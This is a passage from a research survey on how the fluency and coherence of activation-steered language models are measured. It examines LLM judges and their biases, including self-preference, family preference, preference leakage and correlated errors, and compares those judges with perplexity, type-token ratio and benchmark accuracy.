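Suppose a researcher steers a model to hallucinate, to study how invented facts arise. When asked about an obscure treaty, the model gives a date, a signing ceremony and two ambassadors, all invented, in clear, well-organized prose. A fluency judge should give this reply full marks. But Izawa and colleagues' coherence rubric penalizes hallucination, so the score would fall because the steering had worked. Stronger steering would produce more inventions and a lower score, and the tradeoff curve would show a loss of quality even if the writing stayed clear and coherent. A quality gate based on this score would favour the weakest steering.

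The same problem can occur with style. The AxBench rubric lists repetitive structures as a fault, so the passionate coach from the earlier example may lose points for a refrain that the operator wanted.

Telling the judge to make an exception may not be enough. In the study by Macocco and colleagues, models asked to "explain a belief", steered or not, sometimes defined what a belief is. The printed rubric gives a relevance score of 1 to a reply that only comments on the instruction or specifies it further. Yet the judge gave a 2 to 176 outputs that people had rated 1, and most of those the researchers inspected were replies of this kind. Unless the researchers added the rule afterwards, the judge did not apply it reliably.

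Language quality can also affect the target score. To get a 2 for the concept under AxBench's prompt, a reply must incorporate it with "stronger and more natural integration", and a minimal or awkward mention gets a 1. A clumsy reply can therefore lose points for both the concept and fluency. Yang and colleagues changed the prompt to instruct the judge to disregard fluency and to give a 1 only when the concept is present but not obvious. An awkward but unmistakable mention of carrots could get a 1 under AxBench's prompt and a 2 under theirs.

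*Steering Without Breaking* separates the two properties more completely. The instructions in its trait-classification prompt count "match match match" as text about sports, and count broken text as showing a trait if its words clearly do. This keeps fluency and coherence out of the target score, but a model stuck repeating a relevant word can get the maximum score.

Researchers can test for this kind of overlap by comparing human ratings of one property with the judge's scores for several. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people rated the quality of analogies in 90 outputs using the judge's rubric. Their ratings correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy scores as with its scores for fluency or instruction-following, which suggests that the analogy score did not just measure good writing. A fluency judge needs the reverse test, which checks whether human fluency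 ratings correlate more strongly with the judge's fluency scores than with its trait scores.

### Scoring the same texts three times

A judge can give different scores to the same text. Wu and colleagues ran their judge at a temperature of 1.0, so its replies were sampled randomly and a borderline text could get a 1 on one run and a 2 on the next. Yang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so their judge always picked the most probable token. Even then, tiny numerical differences between runs can change a word early in the explanation, which may change everything after it.

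Goyal and colleagues tested repeatability by having GPT-4o-mini score the same 250 outputs three times. The scores were fairly consistent, matching in 87.6% of cases, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. All 250 outputs came from one setting, where the researchers switched off a single feature of a Gemma model instead of adding a steering vector. This affected fluency only moderately, so the test provides little evidence about repeatability on strongly steered text.

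Repeatability is also different from accuracy. A judge that gave every text a 2 would match itself 100% of the time and detect no damage. A judge that always took a point off for bulleted lists would be just as consistent, but would wrongly penalize every good list. Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not errors like these, which occur in every run. Detecting them requires comparing the judge's scores with an outside standard, usually human ratings.

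Repeating a measurement months or years later requires access to the same judge. Wu and colleagues accessed GPT-4o-mini through a general name that the provider can point to a newer version, although they also recorded the exact version they used. A judge with downloadable weights, such as OLMo2-32B, can still be run even if a provider stops offering it. Scores from two judges are not directly comparable, even with the same rubric, because one judge may be stricter.

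### Agreement with people

Three validations compare judges with human raters, but they use different designs and statistics, so their figures do not rank the judges.

| Study | Judge | Outputs | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | GPT-4o-mini | 30 per rater | r = 0.58 | r = 0.57 |
| Macocco and colleagues | OLMo2-32B | 1,200 | kappa = 0.62 | kappa = 0.82 |
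| *Steering Without Breaking* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 73% | 66% |

Yang and colleagues describe the AxBench validation and use it to support their own judge. In that validation, five people each scored 30 outputs from six steering methods. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as well as their scores correlated with one another (0.57). Two people whose scores correlate at 0.57 often disagree. If each rating combines a shared opinion with independent error, a judge that matched the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with a single rater at √0.57, or about 0.75. At 0.58, the judge was about as reliable as one additional person.

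The sample was also small. If the correlation of 0.58 was computed from 30 outputs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.78. Yang and colleagues give no separate figure for fluency, so the judge may have agreed with people less on fluency than on the concept. A correlation also doesn't measure strictness, since a judge that scored every text one point lower than people did would still have a correlation of 1.

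Macocco and colleagues tested the judge's fluency scores more directly. They divided 1,200 outputs among themselves and scored them using the judge's instructions, without knowing which method had produced each one. The results table covers 1,188 of them. The judge and the human rater gave the same fluency score to 1,004 outputs (85%), differed by one point on 169, and differed by two points, the gap between broken and excellent text, on only 15. The weighted kappa was 0.62.

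The human raters agreed with each other more than with the judge. Their average kappa was 0.82 on a separate set of 30 outputs that they all scored, although this figure combines fluency with the other criteria. The judge's kappa with the human raters was 0.78 for the concept and 0.46 for instruction-following. The sample included many obvious loops, so agreement would probably be lower on mildly damaged text.

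*Steering Without Breaking* used a weaker design, in which two authors saw the judge's score for each output and marked whether they agreed with it, rather than scoring the texts independently. Someone who would have given a text a 4 may accept the judge's 3, so this method probably overstates agreement. It also doesn't record whether a rejected score was off by one point or by four.

The authors initially reached the same verdict on only 66% of the fluency scores, with a kappa of 0.24. After settling their disagreements by discussion, they accepted 73% of the fluency scores, compared with 99% for sentiment, 97% for topic and 89% for formality. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in fluency itself, since people also disagree about how many points to deduct for an awkward sentence, while positive sentiment in a film review is much easier to recognise.

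The judge did worst in the middle of the scale. The authors accepted only 55% of its 3s, compared with at least 78% of its scores at the extremes. The 55% is a rough estimate, because they chose the outputs to cover all five scores and all four models, which left about 20 examples per score. The judge was most reliable on texts that least need a judge, such as empty replies and obvious gibberish. Its accuracy matters most in the middle of the scale when choosing a steering strength, because the best setting usually lies just before serious damage begins.

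A validation applies to a particular combination of judge, prompt and kind of text. Yang and colleagues kept the AxBench fluency prompt and the same judge model, so the earlier result is relevant to their fluency scores. It is less relevant to their concept scores because they changed the concept prompt. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with another model would require a new validation even if the rubric stayed the same.

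### Mild damage on a coarse scale

Wu and colleagues found the three-point scale crucial for getting stable scores but, as with human ratings, it may miss mild damage. For example, if steering lowers the quality of a set of replies from 95 to 80 on a finer scale, and the judge gives a 2 to anything above 75, the average stays at 2.0 and the drop doesn't show.

Macocco and colleagues found average fluency close to 2 for steered instruction-tuned models. Most of these outputs were indistinguishable from unsteered ones, so steering probably did little damage. But the average would have been almost the same if steering had made the prose slightly stiffer, so the score could not have been used to rule that out.

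Sets of outputs with the same average score can also differ in how the damage is distributed. A mean of 1.7 could come from 70% of outputs scoring 2 and 30% scoring 1, or from 85% scoring 2 and 15% scoring 0. In the second case, about one user in seven gets an unreadable reply. Goyal and colleagues therefore report the share of outputs at each score. With constant steering of GPT-2 at strengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all outputs were in the lowest category, while the shares for Gemma stayed close to normal in most settings.

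A scale from 0 to 100 lets a judge record smaller differences, but only if it scores consistently. If it gives the same text 82 on one run and 88 on the next, a three-point difference between two single replies means very little. The results from *Steering Without Breaking* suggest that even a five-point scale is hard to apply in the middle. Xenos and colleagues used a 0-to-100 scale for emotions and personality traits and counted only settings with fluency and relevance above 85. Their method kept its lead when they repeated the analysis with other thresholds, so that result didn't depend on exactly what a score of 85 meant.

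### Accurate averages and wrong scores

A judge can rank steering methods correctly while misjudging many individual outputs. In the CCS study, for example, the judge ranked the methods as people did but often disagreed with people about the fluency of single outputs.

An invented example shows how this happens. Method A damages 20% of its outputs and method B damages 40%. The judge flags 70% of damaged outputs, but it also flags 20% of good ones. For A, it flags 14% of all outputs correctly and 16% wrongly, a total of 30%. For B, the total is 28% plus 12%, or 40%. The judge correctly ranks A above B but halves the difference between them. More than half of the outputs it flags for A are undamaged, so using the judge to filter A's outputs would discard more good text than bad.

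The ranking is correct here only because the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both methods. If A produces a theatrical persona and the judge wrongly flags 40% of its good outputs, A's total rises to 46% and B looks better. Collecting more outputs would not help, because the judge would make the same error on them. Pooling all methods in a validation could also hide this error, so researchers need to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings separately for each method and trait.

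Reading a few outputs next to their scores can also expose mistakes that an average hides. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a strongly steered reply to the question about natural selection describes sunshine, laughter and friendship and never mentions evolution. They label it fluent but irrelevant in the heading. The printed scores are 0 for positive sentiment, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, none of which fits the text or the heading. The example before it has the same scores, so this may be a copying error and not a mistake by the judge.

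## Errors that judges share with the steered model

A judge's errors can favour one steering method over another when the judge is connected to the text it scores. The judge may be the model that generated the text or a model from the same family, meaning models that one developer built from similar data. It may give higher scores to text to which it assigns high probability, regardless of the source. Or it may have generated the examples that researchers used to build the steering method.

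A model usually assigns a fairly high probability to the awkward phrases it writes, so it may not penalize them when it acts as the judge. A judge from the same model family may miss them too, possibly because related models tend to assign high probability to each other's text. If the judge wrote the training examples, steering can move the output toward the judge's style, so the judge may miss errors even when it is unrelated to the steered model.

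Stronger steering pushes a model further from its normal wording, so the unsteered model should assign the output lower probability, until the text starts repeating itself and becomes predictable again. If a judge gives higher scores to probable text, that bonus could therefore shrink at moderate steering strengths and return when the text breaks down.

### Self-preference and real quality

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which found that a model's ability to recognise its own news summaries correlated with its preference for them. But a strong model may choose its own text because that text is better. To allow for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the difference between a judge's scores for its own responses and "gold" judgments from other models.

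A judge may also pick its own worse answer because it cannot tell which answer is better, especially on a question it got wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's worse answer with another model's worse answer and asking the judge to choose again. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own worse answers with an average probability of 39.1% and other models' worse answers with a probability of about 32%, which leaves 6.8 points of self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

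When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so these figures depend on its judgment. Some self-preference remained after the control on a multiple-choice exam, where it was 19.3 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

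*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own selections and those it gave others' selections, but nearly every judge ranked Kimi's selections among the best. No positive self-preference remained after the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two lenient judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad ones.

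None of these experiments used steered text, but they suggest caution in steering research because damaged text is often hard to score. A judge can appear to favour its own model when it is only unsure how to score such text, and a judge from another family may be just as unsure.

### Family preference and predictable text

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare pairs of unsteered answers to 194 prompts. The Qwen judge often chose Qwen's answers, but so did the other judges, so counting how often each judge chose its own family would mix preference with quality. To separate the two, the researchers compared how much support the same answers received from different judges.

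| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |

Each model family gained between 3 and 8 percentage points from its own judge. Adding blind human preferences did not reduce the effect, although the two human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 55.4% of the verdicts. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which removes any family preference they contained, so the true preference could be larger.

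Answers from a judge's own family were also more predictable to it, with a typical perplexity of about 2 over the first 400 characters, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, and more predictable answers won more often in general. Predictability may therefore explain much of the family preference. But better writing could also be more predictable, so separating the two effects would require an experiment that changes predictability while keeping quality fixed.

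If every method steers the same model, a constant family bonus applies equally to all the outputs and has little effect on the ranking. A bonus for predictable text can still change the ranking, because one method may stay closer to the model's normal wording than another. That method would then gain points even if readers found both sets of outputs equally fluent.

### When the judge wrote the training examples

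In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on data the judges generated. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the copies against one another.

Suppose a copy wins 60% of its comparisons when its teacher is the judge and 40% when the rival's teacher is the judge. The average is 50%, and the win rate with its own teacher is 20% higher than that. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two copies. With the two student models, the score was 23.6% and 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. Both judges in each test compared the same pair of copies, so a difference in quality alone would not produce a high score. The near-zero scores show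 that training on a judge's data does not always produce a measurable bias.

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both as the judge and to write the examples that contain each concept. The Gemma model they planned to steer wrote the examples without it. The difference between the two sets' average activations captures the concept, but it may also capture general differences between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's. Steering with that difference could therefore make the text more like the judge's writing.

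Leakage would help fine-tuned models most, since they learn to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's examples. It would help difference-of-means vectors less, and sparse autoencoders, which find directions in a model's activations without labelled examples, least. The average overall scores followed this order, with 0.62 to 0.74 out of 2 for fine-tuning, 0.24 for difference of means and 0.17 for sparse autoencoders. But prompting, which does not train Gemma on any of the examples, scored highest at 0.89, so leakage cannot explain the whole ranking, though it may have affected some of the gaps.

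*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained a small add-on to a model's attention layers using *AxBench*'s synthetic data, then scored its outputs with *AxBench*'s procedure. On all six models tested, outputs with the add-on scored higher for fluency than outputs from the same model prompted to include the concept. On Gemma 2 2B, the add-on scored 1.67 and prompting scored 1.06. The prompted models may have included the concept awkwardly, or the training may have improved the prose. But the add-on may also have learned a style that the judge favours. Scoring the same outputs with an unrelated judge would help separate these explanations.

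Herbster and colleagues avoid the problem by having the steered model write both the compassionate and the dismissive examples, so general features of its style should largely cancel when they compare the two sets. Their judge, GPT-oss-120B, is also from a different family than the Llama and Qwen models they steer.

### A model that scored its own writing

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, the Llama 3 model that wrote the emotional texts also rated their comprehensibility. If it overrated all its own writing equally, every score would be too high, but the curve of comprehensibility against steering strength would keep nearly the same shape. The shape could change if the model gave higher scores to text it found more probable. For example, if true comprehensibility fell from 6 to 5 as steering strength rose, and the bonus for probable text fell from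 1 to 0.5, the measured score would fall by 1.5 points instead of 1.

The study cannot measure self-preference, because every text came from the same model. Measuring it would require texts by other models that people found equally comprehensible. Diallo and colleagues also divide each curve by its own maximum, which removes any self-preference bonus that raises all scores by the same percentage. The human and model curves begin to fall at about the same steering strength, so a bonus that changed a lot with strength is unlikely, though a smaller change could go unnoticed.

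The study's data would allow a more sensitive test, because people rated the same texts as the model did. Researchers could put both sets of scores on one scale, subtract the human rating from the model's rating for each text, and check whether the difference rises with the text's probability under the unsteered model. Adding a judge from another model family would show whether the pattern is specific to the model that wrote the texts.

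### Tuning against a judge

Researchers often use a judge to choose a steering strength, then report the same judge's score for the chosen setting. This tends to favor settings that the judge overrates, as well as those that produce good text. Suppose 50 settings all have a true quality of 70 points, and the judge's average score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 50 scores will be about 74.5 on average, so reporting it overstates quality by about 4.5 points.

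Scoring new outputs from the chosen setting would remove this random advantage but not a consistent error. If the judge always gives 5 extra points to the theatrical prose at one setting, that setting is likely to be chosen, and its new outputs will also score about 75.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to try 50 combinations of layer and steering strength for each of 20 concepts, choosing each new combination based on earlier scores. For each combination, the steered model answers 100 questions, and Gemma 3 12B scores the answers from 0 to 100 for concept and coherence. The program looks for the highest average of the two scores. The paper reports the best average found, from the same judge and the same 100 questions, so both random and consistent errors can inflate the result. Two of the three steered models are Gemma models, like the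 judge.

Inflated scores do less harm to the paper's main finding, which is about how efficient the search is. Using the geometry of the activations to rule out unpromising layers reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by about 40%.

Robertson and colleagues also checked their judge against two others. All three scored the same 88,000 Gemma 3 27B answers, generated in a simpler search over a fixed grid of settings. The table compares the judges' average coherence scores for each setting. The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while the Spearman correlation uses only their order.

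| Judges compared | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and Nova 2 Lite | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Nova 2 Lite and Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The Pearson correlations show that the judges agree closely on which settings ruin the text. Robertson and colleagues consider these correlations more informative because many settings are nearly tied, with coherence between 90 and 100. But someone choosing a strength often has to compare settings within that range, where the judges agree less about the order. The setting with the highest product of concept and coherence scores was the same for all three judges for only 9 of the 20 concepts. For 4 concepts, it was different for each judge.

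The check cannot rule out family preference, because the correlations would be the same if the Gemma judge added 10 points to every answer from the Gemma model. The Gemma judge gave a higher average concept score (59.2) than GPT-4.1 mini (47.7) or Nova 2 Lite (40.1), but it may be more lenient in general. Having the same judges score the steered Llama model's answers would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap between the Gemma judge's scores and the others' were much smaller on Llama's answers, family preference would be a likely cause.

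A more direct test of tuning would use GPT-4.1 mini's scores to measure how far the setting selected using Gemma's scores falls below the setting GPT-4.1 mini scored highest. A small gap would mean that the disagreement has little practical effect. The existing 88,000 sets of scores are enough to calculate it.

Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on half of their instructions and report results on the other half. This removes most of the advantage the chosen strength gains by chance, but the same judge scores both halves, so its consistent errors remain. Herbster and colleagues use the same judge to apply their coherence gate and to report coherence. They also run a tournament in which that judge compares pairs of replies, but this tests only the scoring format, not the judge's preferences.

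### Why judges from different developers can agree on a mistake

An unsteered judge from another model family avoids the most obvious connections to the steered model, provided that it did not write the training examples. The judge has to be unsteered because a vector that makes a phrase more likely in the output could also make it seem more natural to the judge. But models from different families can still miss the same errors, because developers train them on overlapping web text and refine them with similar methods. Developers may also train on one another's outputs, which can pass one model's preferences to another.

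In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges were each wrong on 8% of items, they would both be wrong on about 0.6%. At 7.7 times that rate, they would both be wrong on about 5%, which is most of each judge's errors.

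Using models from different developers did little to reduce the correlation. In a larger group that also included three Gemini models, it averaged 0.42 between frontier models from different developers and 0.40 between the Gemini models. Adjusting for item difficulty hardly changed the average on the same benchmark. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause.

Correlated errors reduce the value of a panel of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much independent information as this many judges:

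effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families. The models decided how two sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with 100 human annotations per item.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
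| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six plus five smaller open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli's panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Adding smaller open models increased the independent information because they made different mistakes from the frontier models. But the effective number doesn't measure accuracy. By majority vote, the panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. In another of Kohli's tests, the best single judge scored 84.2% and the full panel 77.7%. Even when all nine judges in the table's test agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

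These tests used tasks with labelled answers, so correlations between judges' fluency scores could be higher or lower. Still, three judges scoring the same 100 steered outputs do not provide 300 independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a difference was statistically significant when every vote was treated as independent, but not when each item counted once.

### Inserted faults and checks without a judge

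Researchers can look for shared mistakes by inserting faults of known severity into good text. Wang and colleagues tested perplexity similarly, by repeating tokens and removing punctuation. To test a judge, researchers could take replies from a model in the judge's own family and from another developer's model, then make copies with one, three or ten words missing per hundred. Other copies could contain a repeated sentence or one that contradicts the advice before it.

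A useful judge's score should fall as the faults get worse. If removing one word per hundred doesn't lower the score at all, the judge cannot detect that level of damage. If the same faults lower scores by 12 points for another developer's replies but by only 7 for replies from the judge's own model family, the judge may be overlooking faults in familiar text. Giving the same damaged replies to several judges would show whether they miss the same faults.

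The test should include undamaged replies that already show the intended trait, such as theatrical prose from a prompted model. If a judge marks these replies down before any faults are inserted, it is penalizing the style. The inserted faults should also resemble steering damage, since a judge may notice missing words but overlook a gradual change of topic. Repetition loops are easy to insert at different lengths, but people would still need to rate how severe each case of topic drift is.

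Checks that don't use a judge can also share a judge's errors. Herbster and colleagues measure cross-entropy with the unsteered model, which gives better scores to more probable text. If a judge does the same, agreement between the two is little evidence that readers would find the text fluent. Herbster and colleagues also measure how close the steered replies are in meaning to those of an unsteered model instructed to show the trait. This measure doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but it can give a low score to a good reply that takes a different approach. Repetition counts avoid both problems, and they separated the steering methods in the honesty conversations when coherence scores did not.

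## How the measures compare on the same steered texts

Different measures often give conflicting results on the same steered outputs. These conflicts depend mostly on how the text broke down and what each measure counts.

### Perplexity, type-token ratio and judged fluency

Macocco and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, each in a base version, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to act as an assistant.

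Every version ran under six conditions. In three of them, the researchers either left the model alone, told it in the prompt that it specialized in a concept, or fine-tuned it on 400 sentences about the concept. The other three were activation steering methods: CAA; ITI, which adds a direction learned by a classifier; and Linear AcT, which rescales and shifts activations to resemble those for text about the concept.

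Of the 60 concepts, 50 were specific, such as carrot, kidney and golf, and the other 10 were the categories they belong to. For each combination of model, condition and concept, the model wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. The prompts, such as "Tell a story" or "Describe a place", were vague so that almost any concept could fit.

Macocco and colleagues tested four models, each in two versions, under six conditions, for a total of 48 combinations. They averaged every measure within each combination, then calculated Spearman correlations between the averages for measures that need little compute and those for their judge model's scores. The toxicity row in this table comes from a separate experiment on removing toxic language.

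| Cheap measure | Judge's score | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning between output and concept | Presence of the concept | 0.97 |
| Share of outputs a classifier labels non-toxic | Absence of toxicity | 0.96 |
| Similarity in meaning between output and prompt | Instruction-following | 0.83 |
| Type-token ratio | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Perplexity | Fluency | 0 |

Perplexity did not correlate with fluency because it was low for the repetitive loops that steered base models often produced and high for the fine-tuned models' ornate but fluent prose. The type-token ratio did better because it was low for loops and high for ornate prose.

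Some of the 0.81 correlation may come from differences between the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model. Steering did little damage to the instruction-tuned versions, whose outputs also tended to be shorter and have a richer vocabulary. Both features raise the type-token ratio. A researcher choosing between steering methods for one base model needs to know how well the ratio works among base models alone, which could be checked by calculating the correlation separately for the 24 base combinations.

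### What a correlation over averages can show

A Spearman correlation of 0 means that fluency didn't consistently rise or fall with perplexity across the 48 combinations. Perplexity could still carry information about fluency. If fluency were best at moderate perplexity and poor at both extremes, the correlation could be 0, but a range of acceptable perplexity values would still help identify fluent text.

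If the 48 averages were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.3 to 0.3 for perplexity and about 0.67 to 0.89 for the type-token ratio. The real intervals are probably wider, because each model version supplies six of the averages.

How well the measures' per-method averages correlate also depends on the kinds of damage in the sample. Suppose that good replies have a type-token ratio of 0.6 and a fluency score of 2, while looping replies have a ratio of 0.2 and a fluency score of 0. Method A loops in 10% of its replies, so it averages 0.56 for the ratio and 1.8 for fluency. Method B loops in half of its replies and averages 0.40 and 1.0. A study that included only methods like these would find a perfect correlation, with both measures ranking A above B. Method C scrambles half of its replies without adding repetition. Its average fluency is 1.0, the same as B's, but its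 average ratio is 0.60, which is better than A's.

Macocco and colleagues share this concern and doubt that the type-token ratio will be sensitive enough for future steering methods whose damage is subtler than repeating the target concept. Yet they also suggest trying to improve steering methods by training them to maximize the ratio. That would be risky, since a method could raise its ratio by scrambling words or stopping early.

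They also suggest that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models, though it is less reliable for judging individual outputs. Their own result gives little support for this, because the correlation of 0 came from comparing averages for models and methods. Perplexity may still work for a narrower comparison, such as one model steered by one method at several strengths, where ornate prose from fine-tuned models does not affect the scores.

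### Perplexity and coherence under persona steering

Izawa and colleagues measured both coherence and perplexity on the same steered answers. They steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and loser. At each steering strength, the model answered 20 questions under ten sets of instructions, and they averaged the results over five runs. They used GPT-4.1 mini to score the answers for coherence and the unsteered model to calculate their perplexity.

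Steering in either direction eventually lowered coherence, but steering toward a persona lowered it sooner and more steeply. Perplexity did not reflect this difference in Qwen, where it rose by a similar amount in both directions. This is probably because steering with equal strength in opposite directions can move the text equally far from the unsteered model's usual wording, even if one direction produces restrained prose and the other produces nonsense.

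When Izawa and colleagues steered Llama toward a persona, perplexity rose markedly, roughly matching the fall in coherence. They do not explain why the two models differed. Qwen's broken answers, including the looping ones about recycling, may have been more repetitive, which would have kept perplexity down. Counting repetitions in both models' outputs would test this.

When perplexity and a judge disagree, the judge could be wrong. Izawa and colleagues therefore showed three people 60 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was more coherent. Both answers strongly expressed the persona, so a dislike of the persona could not easily decide the choice. People agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time. However, every pair contained one answer with a coherence score above 80 and one with a score between 10 and 30. The result therefore supports the judge on severe damage but provides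 little evidence about whether a fall from 90 to 80 reflects a real loss of coherence.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had already found this disagreement between perplexity and coherence ratings in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They steered four models toward simple topics such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and had them continue 210 open-ended prompts for 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B both computed the perplexities and rated coherence, and the results still did not match, so the two measures can disagree even when they come from the same model. Bhalla and colleagues suspected that repetitive text was the cause and gave the perplexity results little weight.

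Their coherence ratings had better support. On 100 outputs per steered model, the ratings correlated with human ratings, with coefficients from 0.71 to 0.94. The r² values reported with these correlations are not their squares, so the exact figures are uncertain. The ratings also tended to fall as a rule-based grammar checker found more errors, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.96.

Two of the printed outputs show that a judge and a type-token ratio can fail on the same texts. One strongly steered output begins a sentence about a beginner class and then repeats "initially" until it reaches the length limit. Another names Deepak Chopra as a favorite scientist and describes years of yoga and meditation, with some repeated phrasing. Most readers would consider the first far worse, but the judge gave both a coherence score of 5, and both have a type-token ratio of about 0.6. The first output's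 ratio is that high because the output is so short that its normal opening supplies most of the words. A rule that flags any word repeated several times in a row would separate the two.

### Knowledge tests and written reasoning

Many steering papers also report accuracy on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, on the assumption that a damaged model should get more answers wrong. Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at steering strengths where the model's open-ended answers had become incoherent.

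They also used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. IFEval scores declined modestly, and only at steering strengths where coherence had already collapsed. Both benchmarks use their own prompts, so these results compare the measures at the same steering settings but on different texts.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, scored coherence and accuracy on the same replies. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that takes a plain-language request such as "be funny", looks for matching features in a sparse autoencoder, and changes those features while the model writes. They tested 14 requested behaviours at Goodfire's recommended strength.

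Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini scored the coherence of each reply from 1 to 5. Each model gave 9,576 replies across four conditions.

| Condition | 8B coherence | 8B accuracy | 70B coherence | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.6 | 64.1% | 4.9 | 85.5% |
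| Request in the prompt | 4.6 | 66.2% | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 2.5 | 52.9% | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Across individual replies, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.302 for the smaller model and 0.307 for the larger one. Replies with a coherence score near 1 were right 30 to 35% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Replies with a score of 5 were right 70 to 90% of the time.

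Coherence and accuracy are much more closely related when averaged, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 across the four averages for each model in the table. Averaging over thousands of replies removes most of the variation unrelated to steering, such as how hard each question is. A fall in average coherence was therefore a good sign that a condition had reduced accuracy, at least in this small set of four conditions. But for individual replies, the correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so a coherence score is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. The correlation of 0.81 for type-token ratio also comes from averages, so it doesn't show that the ratio predicts fluency better than coherence predicts accuracy.

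Coherence and accuracy are also only loosely related across the requested behaviours. On the smaller model, Auto Steer's humorous replies had lower coherence than its educational replies (1.4 versus 1.7) but higher accuracy (32.2% versus 24.7%).

### Does the answer format explain the difference?

Both studies steered Llama 3.1 8B toward humour, but MMLU accuracy barely changed in one and fell to about half its usual level in the other. The model or the trait alone can't explain this difference. Weak steering probably doesn't explain the stable scores either, since they persisted at strengths that ruined open-ended answers.

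The answer format is a plausible cause. Izawa and colleagues had the model generate one answer per question, always choosing the most probable token, but they do not describe the form of the answer. MMLU tests often ask for just a letter. If theirs did, steering had very few tokens to disrupt. A model that writes out its reasoning has many more chances to make an error, and each error can affect the text that follows. If each token had a 0.5% chance of ruining the answer, a one-token answer would avoid this 99.5% of the time, but a 200-token answer would avoid it only 37% of the time.

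The IFEval results fit this explanation. IFEval requires answers longer than a single letter, and its scores fell somewhat under the same steering that left MMLU scores almost unchanged. This is weak evidence, though, because IFEval also tests a different ability.

The format also affects scoring. Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it had no valid marker for the final answer. Missing markers were strongly associated with incoherence, so this rule itself creates some of the correlation between coherence and accuracy. They do not say how many markers were missing. If steering had not affected the accuracy of completed answers, missing markers in 30% of the smaller model's replies would explain its whole drop from 66.2% to 46.3%. For the larger model, 16% would be enough. The educational replies were slightly less accurate than guessing, so many of them probably had no usable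 answer.

An unusable answer is still a failure for the person who asked, but it isn't enough to show that steering damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning, which is what Sprejer and colleagues conclude. Steering might only have stopped the model from writing the correct answer in the required form.

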